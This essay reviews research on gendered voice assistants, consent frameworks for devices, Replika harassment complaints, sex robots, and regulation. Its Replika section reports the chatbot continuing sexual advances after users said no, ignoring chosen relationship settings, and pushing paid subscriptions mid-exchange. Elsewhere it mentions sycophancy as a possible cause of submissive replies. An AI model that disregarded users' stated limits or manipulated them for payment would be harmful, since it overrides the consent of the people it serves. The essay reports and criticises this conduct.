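In 2021, Strengers wrote an essay about Alexa's constant apologies. Apologising is part of an assistant's manner, so it can easily continue after a change of voice. *Beyond bullshit* quotes the chatbot Copilot telling a user, in text rather than speech, that it was "really sorry" after the user said a wrong answer had cost them $130. Google's *Apologies*, a page of advice for designers, recommends avoiding apologies in general because too many sound repetitive and weaken users' confidence in the persona. Google's reason is commercial, but a designer who followed the advice would make a less servile assistant.

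*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) describes an experiment that varied both an assistant's voice and how it responded to its own mistakes. Forty people, 21 women and 19 men, each did six shopping tasks with a mock smart speaker that an experimenter controlled from behind a partition. The speaker had a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice. In each task it confused words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower", and then either apologised or offered a $10 credit.

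People found the apologising assistant warmer, but were more satisfied with how the credit resolved the mistake (4.47 against 4.22). Men reacted more to an apology in the feminine voice, averaging 1.47 smiles, nods and similar responses, against 0.61 for the masculine voice. This partly supports the worry about apologetic feminine assistants, though smiles and frowns counted equally as reactions. Men also interrupted the mistakes about twice as often as women did (19.8 percent against 9.6 percent), and the assistant's voice made no detectable difference. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, degendering the voice won't stop men from interrupting.

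Mahmood and Huang see promise in ambiguous voices because listeners rated theirs as less warm than the feminine one, and so less tied to a feminine stereotype. But listeners also found it the most robotic of the three voices, which could explain the lower warmth rating just as well. Nor was the voice, a masculine one raised by two semitones, very ambiguous. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), it was rated 3.25 in a pilot test, close to the middle, but 3.93 in the main experiment. This is a problem for degendering, since a voice that seems ambiguous in one listening test can sound clearly gendered in the next.

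Designers who want to queer an assistant by changing its personality need to know whether listeners can hear that personality in its voice. For *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Guarenti Zangari and colleagues (2026) made four synthetic voices from recordings of an introverted and an extroverted speaker of each gender. They played two voices of the same gender to each of 388 students, who rated how extroverted each one sounded. The students could tell the introvert from the extrovert in the female voices but not in the male ones. This difference may reflect the particular voices used rather than their gender, because each type had only one voice and the introverted man had a noticeable Southern US accent. The study still suggests that designers need to test each persona with listeners, since the intended personality may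 not come through.

Ross and colleagues studied voices already on sale. The voice company ElevenLabs offers equal numbers of male and female flirtatious personas, with names such as "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet rogue". The researchers chose six of these and four ordinary presenters. Each flirtatious voice read both a seductive script and a neutral passage. The researchers then had 120 listeners in the United States and Canada pick three adjectives for each recording from a list of 36.

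When the voices read the seductive script, 57 percent of the adjectives listeners chose for the female voices were sexualised, compared with 46 percent for the male voices. With the neutral passage, these shares fell to 36 percent for the female voices and 18 percent for the male. The drop was much larger for the male voices, probably because the female voices were still breathy and sighing. Across all the recordings, listeners more often chose submissive words for female voices and dominant or positive words for male ones. One listener thought a voice sounded like "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy".

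Equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal portrayals, which is the best evidence here for Strengers and Kennedy's claim that adding male voices isn't enough. It also shows that neutral wording can't degender a voice with a stereotyped delivery. However, the sample was only six voices from one company, ElevenLabs, and all six were flirtatious characters, who would be expected to sound seductive. Queering would require ElevenLabs to offer different kinds of men and women, and in their first look through the catalogue the researchers found only one gender-neutral persona, an ageless being called "The abyssal echo".

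Brennan and Cheong encountered this problem in practice when they helped design an AI host for an event platform. The host had a male voice, and a faculty member asked for a female alternative. If they changed only the voice, people would choose between the two purely by gender. They proposed a separate character with her own personality instead, but realized that if she turned out warmer and more deferential, they would reinforce the stereotype even more. Their solution is to specify how the characters should differ and then measure whether they differ in those ways.

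Their own tests suggest why measuring is necessary. They built 17 characters on the same model, changing only each character's written description. On two questions about dealing with a friend and a coworker, a sceptical character and an earnest one sounded nothing alike but gave nearly the same core advice. The sceptic mainly added precautions, such as gathering evidence before going to a manager. Two questions are very little evidence, but a company that queers its assistant by rewriting the description should check whether the new character also behaves differently when someone asks it to remind Mum about the washing.

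## Consent, abuse and rules for makers

A queered assistant with a gruff voice could still record the household without permission and be designed to tolerate any amount of abuse. In the manifesta's remaining demands, which are about conduct, Strengers and Kennedy call for affirmative consent to be built into devices, ethical guidelines for the companies that make them, and a way for buyers to check how products were designed. They also want people to stop blaming the feminine persona when something goes wrong.

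Consent can mean that a device asks its owner's permission before it listens, advises or flirts. It can also mean that a sex robot behaves as though its own consent mattered, although it has none to give.

### Asking the owner

The year after the book, in *What Can HCI Learn from Sexual Consent?*, Strengers, Sadowski and colleagues (2021) worked out what the owner's consent might involve. (HCI is human-computer interaction.) They started from FRIES, a popular model of sexual consent in which agreement must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Most technology falls well short of this. In an opinion piece summarised by Nickels (2021) in *How sexual consent can help us design better technology*, Sadowski and Strengers complained that companies usually ask for a single yes or no at sign-up and then stop asking.

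Their alternative borrows from BDSM (bondage, domination and related erotic play), where partners agree on boundaries beforehand and keep checking them. They call it TEASE: traffic lights, establish ongoing dialogue, aftercare, safewords, and explicate soft and hard limits. The acronym doesn't follow the order in which a household would meet these steps. Take a smart fridge that comments on what people eat, with details invented here for illustration:

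1. **Limits.** During set-up, the owner sets a hard limit (never mention anyone's weight) and a soft one (suggest smaller portions only occasionally).
2. **Safeword.** The owner picks a word that stops all advice at once, with no menu and no "Are you sure?"
3. **Traffic lights.** When the fridge comments on a late-night snack, "green" lets it carry on, "amber" makes it ease off, and "red" ends the subject.
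4. **Ongoing dialogue.** Every few weeks the fridge asks whether the limits still suit, since someone may have started a diet or developed an eating disorder.
5. **Aftercare.** If a conversation has upset someone, the fridge checks on them afterwards and offers to delete the record.

Strengers, Sadowski and colleagues apply the model to games that involve the body, smart devices that try to persuade people, and intimate interactions with humanlike devices. It fits the last of these most naturally. Few people will feel enthusiastic about a fridge's data settings, and repeated consent requests from a fridge may be more annoying than none. Im, Dimond and colleagues, in *Yes*, applied affirmative consent to social media platforms, also in 2021. Later researchers use a version of their model that replaces "enthusiastic" with "unburdensome", which seems the better word for most household technology.

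European privacy law already contains part of the idea. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), which discusses voice assistants, notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Companies can still turn the request into "consent theatre" by designing it so that people are likely to accept. Speech adds another difficulty, because the assistant may not identify who said yes. Unlike a phone, which usually has a lock, a kitchen speaker picks up the voices of parents, children and guests, so a teenager could lift a limit that someone else had set.

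### Replika's broken stop signals

The best evidence on what happens without working consent comes from Replika, a companion chatbot made by Luka. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 Google Play Store reviews from 2017 to 2023. They filtered these for length and negative sentiment, used a language model to pick out likely complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and removed the false positives by hand, which left 800 reviews.

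In 22.1 percent of the 800 reviews, users described sexual behaviour that continued after they had objected. Another 13.2 percent mentioned unwanted photos or requests for them. Replika already had rough versions of the TEASE steps, as users could vote down a message, tell the chatbot to stop, or choose a relationship such as friend or sibling. Yet 10.6 percent of the reviews described these controls failing. The chatbot flirted with one user who had picked "brother" specifically to prevent it.

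Namvarpour and colleagues draw directly on Strengers's 2021 paper in recommending traffic lights, a foolproof safeword, regular check-ins, aftercare and limits that the chatbot remembers. They propose these features but do not test them. The failures suggest that making the safeword foolproof matters most. A language model that reads the safeword as ordinary conversation may carry on regardless. A separate program that ends the exchange whenever the word appears would be more reliable.

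Luka also had a commercial reason not to make stopping easy. In 11.6 percent of the reviews, users complained that the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue. Complaints peaked around the end of 2022, after the company let its avatars send erotic selfies. Regulation appears to have been more effective than users' thousands of downvotes. When Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, the developers restricted erotic role-play and complaints fell significantly.

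These figures cover only people who complained, so they can't show how common the experience was. Even at the peak, harassment complaints made up less than 3 percent of a month's reviews. The reviews also don't record the users' gender, so they can't show whether women fared worse.

### Sex robots that refuse

The case for simulated consent rests on a worry about what the owner learns, since a robot can't be wronged by being ignored. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) describes the fear that "ever-consenting" sex robots could become an ideal against which abusers measure people who refuse. Strengers and Kennedy think the present market for sex robots works against gender equality, but Paxling reports that they see advantages if makers build in affirmative consent.

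How makers build refusal into a robot matters a great deal. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Automating Sexual Injustice*, uses the legal scholar Sinziana Gutiu's term "roboticization of consent" for designs in which a voice command overrides a robot's refusal. Some robots reportedly simulate resistance and then comply. This design is arguably worse than a robot that can't refuse, because it makes refusal part of the fantasy.

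Bhardwaj's remedy is to make some refusals permanent. The robot would never act out a non-consensual scene or drop a simulated "no", whatever its owner said. An auditor would try to override the refusal, and the product would fail the audit if any attempt worked. Few other proposals in the debate would be so quick to test. But buyers may not pay thousands of dollars for a robot that refuses them, and Bhardwaj expects the proposal to conflict with commercial pressure and with the lack of regulation in the sex technology industry.

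Even a permanent refusal may teach owners to treat consent as an obstacle. *Scripting Consent Fictions in Sex Technology Imaginaries* (Nguyen, 2023) studied sex robots programmed to refuse and apps that record people's consent, and found that they frame consent as something to clear before gratification. If a robot agrees whenever its owner enters the right sequence of compliments, the owner practises finding that sequence rather than asking what another person wants. TEASE could have the same problem if an owner treated each check-in as a password prompt.

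### How assistants answer abuse

Many people who will never own a sex robot have insulted a voice assistant. In 2017 the journalist Leah Fessler systematically tested how Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home replied to verbal abuse and sexual comments. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) reports that none of them challenged the user. They tended to thank the user, dodge the remark, joke or flirt, and Siri gave its "blush" reply to more than one insult.

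Leppälampi and colleagues suggest that the replies may partly reflect sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with whoever is talking to them. If so, a company could produce a submissive assistant without anyone writing it as a submissive woman, though users would hear the same replies. People wrote most of the replies that assistants gave in 2017, so a deliberate script seems a more likely explanation for those.

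Fessler provoked the assistant and read its replies, which works well when replies are scripted. Current assistants generate new answers each time, and their behaviour can shift during a conversation. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) therefore describes a test in which researchers repeatedly sent synthetic abusive prompts to language models and human coders reviewed the replies. The researchers caution that the results apply to particular configurations at a particular time. A company can change a model's manner overnight or add a flirtatious persona, so a good result for the underlying model is weak evidence of how a companion app built on it will behave.

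In the Replika complaints, the software makes the advances, the reverse of Fessler's situation. Strengers and Kennedy worried about an assistant too passive to object to harassment. But a companion designed to please can apparently also continue its advances after a user says "no", so programming assistants to object to harassment would solve only part of the problem.

### Does any of this harm women?

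All these tests examine the machine, and none measures what happens to the person who insults it. This gap is central to the historian Maines's criticism. She finds a great deal in the book about what might happen but very little about how to measure what has happened. She doubts that there are enough reliable baseline data to say that feminised devices are damaging relations between people. She adds that the book claims things have changed over time but offers little data from before 2000.

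Maines also points out that people swore at household equipment long before it could talk. Her late father-in-law, a millwright, was certain that machinery ran better when he swore at it. Rudeness to subordinates, including those of the same sex, is not new either. She wonders why the book never mentions the industrial robots that have built cars for decades. She asks whether someone can exploit a robot that produces an orgasm but not one that produces a car. She also asks whether people would treat the factory robots differently if they had feminine voices, and whether swearing at them would then put human car workers at risk.

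The point about swearing is weaker than the point about measurement, because Kennedy's concern is specifically with objects that people see as human and feminine. A mill has no woman's name and doesn't respond to insults with thanks. But Maines's question about the factory robots could be tested by giving the same machine different voices and watching how people behave. Mahmood and Huang's shopping experiment came close to this. It found no detectable effect of voice on interruptions, which mildly favours Maines, although interrupting is very different from abuse.

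Kennedy's reply, which she gave to Digital Trends in 2020, is that the danger is abuse becoming normal, whether or not any single owner copies it. Some sex robots, for instance, have a personality setting called "frigid", and she said mistreating them "just feeds the culture".

A study that found no change in individual owners would not refute this claim. To support it, researchers would need to show that people who hear an assistant laugh off harassment become more tolerant of harassment between humans, or that attitudes worsen where such devices spread. The second would be very hard to show because many other things also differ between countries and change from year to year.

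The work on sex robots doesn't fill the gap. Bhardwaj cites writers who warn that practising on submissive machines could erode empathy and spill over into human relationships, but these are mostly arguments about character. Kaufman (2020), in *Reprogramming consent*, analysed what real users wrote about Harmony on the "Club RealDoll" forum. Their posts can reveal the attitudes to consent that owners express, but not whether owners learned those attitudes from the product or bought it because of them.

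Rewriting a flirtatious reply costs a company almost nothing, so even a modest chance that the reply causes harm is a decent reason to change it. Restricting what adults may buy would need much better evidence of harm.

Maines also complains that the book doesn't explain clearly how a feminist reboot would reduce the risks. She accepts that some risks are real, including identity theft, stalking, invasions of privacy and assistants that order unwanted goods. A new persona would address none of these. The consent proposals would help with some, since an assistant that asked before recording or buying would collect less data and make fewer mistakes. They would not stop a hacker, or a controlling partner who set up the system and holds the password.

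Paxling wants people to stop treating smart wives as quick technical fixes for the division of housework and to care for them as "beloved, relational artefacts", which she thinks would also increase equity between humans and machines. For Kennedy, abuse of a device matters because of what it does to people, while Paxling also cares about the relationship with the device. Paxling's view would give people a reason to be polite to Alexa even if Maines were right about spillover.

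The more people love a device, the more power its maker has over them, and this can also harm them. Luka made money from users' affection for its chatbot, Replika, by selling subscriptions. Reviews show that some users who had come to depend on Replika for emotional support were distressed when it turned sexual.

### Blaming the company

Strengers and Kennedy want people to direct their anger at the device's maker. When users found that Siri would swear if asked for a second definition of "mother", reporters wrote that Siri had "a bad mouth", according to Digital Trends. The headlines presented Siri as a badly behaved woman, although someone at Apple had chosen the source of the definitions and failed to filter it.

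In the Replika reviews, several users who ran into the paywall called the chatbot a prostitute, although Luka had designed the sales pitch and kept the money. Others blamed the company, which one said "should be embarrassed". So users can distinguish the company from the persona, at least when the sales tactic is crude. Kennedy told DW that the more important question is whether people trust "the corporation behind the woman".

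Namvarpour and colleagues argue that Luka could be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products. The revised directive covers AI systems that keep learning after sale, and it includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised. Someone who developed an anxiety disorder after a chatbot's advances might therefore have a claim. A woman who objects that Alexa makes women look servile would struggle to bring one because she has no comparable injury.

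### Guidelines, verification and public money

The manifesta relies on ethical guidelines and what Kennedy calls "a form of verification" to address harms that no court would compensate. She told DW that verification should give buyers some confidence in how a company designed a device and in the representations it will "perpetuate in their household". Buyers should also be able to learn whether the device can assist everyone at home or suits only "a white man".

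An inspector could check the last point fairly easily by having people of different ages, sexes and accents give the same commands and comparing the errors. Representation is harder to check. Ross and colleagues' adjective test could produce a score, but someone would have to decide how many submissive adjectives are too many. Bhardwaj proposes auditing the range of body types and personalities a maker offers, and how many co-designers come from marginalised groups. A company could pass both audits and still sell devices modelled on an obliging housewife.

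In 2023 the Biden administration announced the US Cyber Trust Mark, a certification and labelling programme meant to help buyers find smart devices that are less vulnerable to attack. Security suits a label because buyers broadly agree on what makes a device secure. A label for how devices represent women would be harder to design because buyers disagree about what a good representation is, and Strengers and Kennedy's own preference for variety makes a single standard awkward.

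Sex technology would need its own rules. Kennedy helped organise a hackathon on sex technology with Zahra Stardust and Kath Albury. ADM+S reports that one team designed a platform to connect sex technology businesses with marginalised communities, who would assess products' social impact and accessibility during development. The event's report, *Public interest sex tech hackathon*, values the industry at about $30 billion and notes that little research exists on its governance.

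Governments can also attach conditions to research money. Under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, the European Commission introduced a default requirement that grant recipients include the "gender dimension" in their work. The Commission's examples included virtual assistants, chatbots and social robots. The policy had already been announced when DW asked Strengers about it in December 2020, and she called it "a fantastic move" because researchers so often fail to consider gender at all. The requirement applies while a project is still taking shape, which is when Kennedy thinks attention to gender does the most good. But it binds only grant recipients, and Amazon and Apple can develop their assistants without the grants.
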